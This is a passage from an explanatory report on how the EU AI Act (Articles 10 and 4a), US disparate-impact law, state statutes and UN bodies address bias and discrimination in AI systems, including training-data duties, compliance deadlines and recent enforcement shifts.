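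Besides addressing missing groups, Article 10 requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. This should draw attention to the use of a label such as cost when the aim is to find sick patients. Providers must also check for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as in the feedback loop in predictive policing. They must take appropriate measures against the biases they find, but the article does not set a maximum gap between groups.

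The regulation of July 2026 left the wording on representativeness unchanged. It moved the rule on sensitive data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. EU data protection law normally restricts the use of information on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use it when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under six conditions:

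1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. The provider limits reuse and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why the data were necessary.

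The fourth condition protects privacy, but it may also keep out independent researchers like those who found the bias in the hospital software. The fifth may make it harder to repeat a test after an update.

Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. A social media company could use it to check whether its hate-speech detector treats ethnic groups differently, but the article does not oblige it to. The EU's data protection bodies had recommended allowing such use only where the potential harm from bias was serious enough, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The final text requires a likely effect on health, safety or fundamental rights, or a risk of unlawful discrimination.

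Providers can already use Article 4a, but the duties in Article 10 do not apply yet. For systems in listed areas such as hiring, the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, the reasons for the postponement are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

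Older systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without complying with Article 10 until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

### Disparate impact in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 10 of the EU AI Act. American discrimination law applies to an employer's decisions, not to the training data behind them. An employer that uses a biased hiring tool can still break that law under the doctrine of disparate impact, the American version of indirect discrimination.

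The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. President Trump issued an executive order against it in April 2025, and by September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had stopped pursuing such cases, according to Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact*. In December, the Justice Department shifted its enforcement of the law on federally funded organisations towards intentional discrimination.

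On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department challenged the constitutionality of the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact. Three weeks later, the EEOC withdrew two nearly 40-year-old documents, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports. Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) reports that the agency has also proposed withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. The EEOC's guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring software is no longer on its website, according to the National Law Review.

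Despite these changes, disparate impact remains a basis for lawsuits unless Congress amends the employment statute or the Supreme Court overrules its earlier decisions, as Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* explains. Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination* notes that workers and applicants have already sued over employers' use of AI, so employers still have reason to test their tools. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that statistics that once supported a disparate-impact claim may now serve as evidence of intentional discrimination.

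The focus on intent may also influence which remedies employers choose. Since 1991, federal law has prohibited different cutoff scores for different races in employment tests, so an employer cannot lower the cutoff for a racial group that a model underrates. Choosing a better label is probably safer, because the model does not need data on anyone's race.

Several states are moving in the opposite direction. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that New York and New Jersey expanded their disparate-impact rules in December 2025 and that Illinois has written the doctrine into law. California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Connecticut and Minnesota already recognised it. According to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, four states have recently adopted disparate impact, the Uniform Guidelines or both by statute. The four-fifths rule could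 therefore still apply in some states even if the federal government abandons it.

Colorado has had more trouble regulating AI directly. Its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination never took effect, and the state replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as focusing less on the technology and more on its outcomes. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) calls it narrower than the old one and notes that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions.

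In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to give businesses at least twelve months after it publishes its final rules. The state has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. By contrast, civil rights advocates worry that federal policy will stop states from regulating discriminatory AI, Brown (2026) reports in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*.

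### The United Nations

The UN convention against racial discrimination, which the United States ratified in 1994, covers distinctions with a discriminatory "purpose or effect", so it covers more than the intentional discrimination that the US government now concentrates on. In 2020 the committee that monitors the convention warned in its General Recommendation No. 36 about the feedback loop in predictive policing.

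The main UN statement on AI and racial discrimination is a 2024 report to the Human Rights Council by Ashwini K.P., the special rapporteur on racism. She rejects the idea that technology is neutral and asks governments to base their rules for AI on an understanding of systemic racism. She recommends a legal duty to assess the human rights effects of AI systems, with explicit criteria for racial and ethnic bias. She also urges governments to consider banning systems that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, a remedy that does not depend on better data. Her recommendations are not legally binding.
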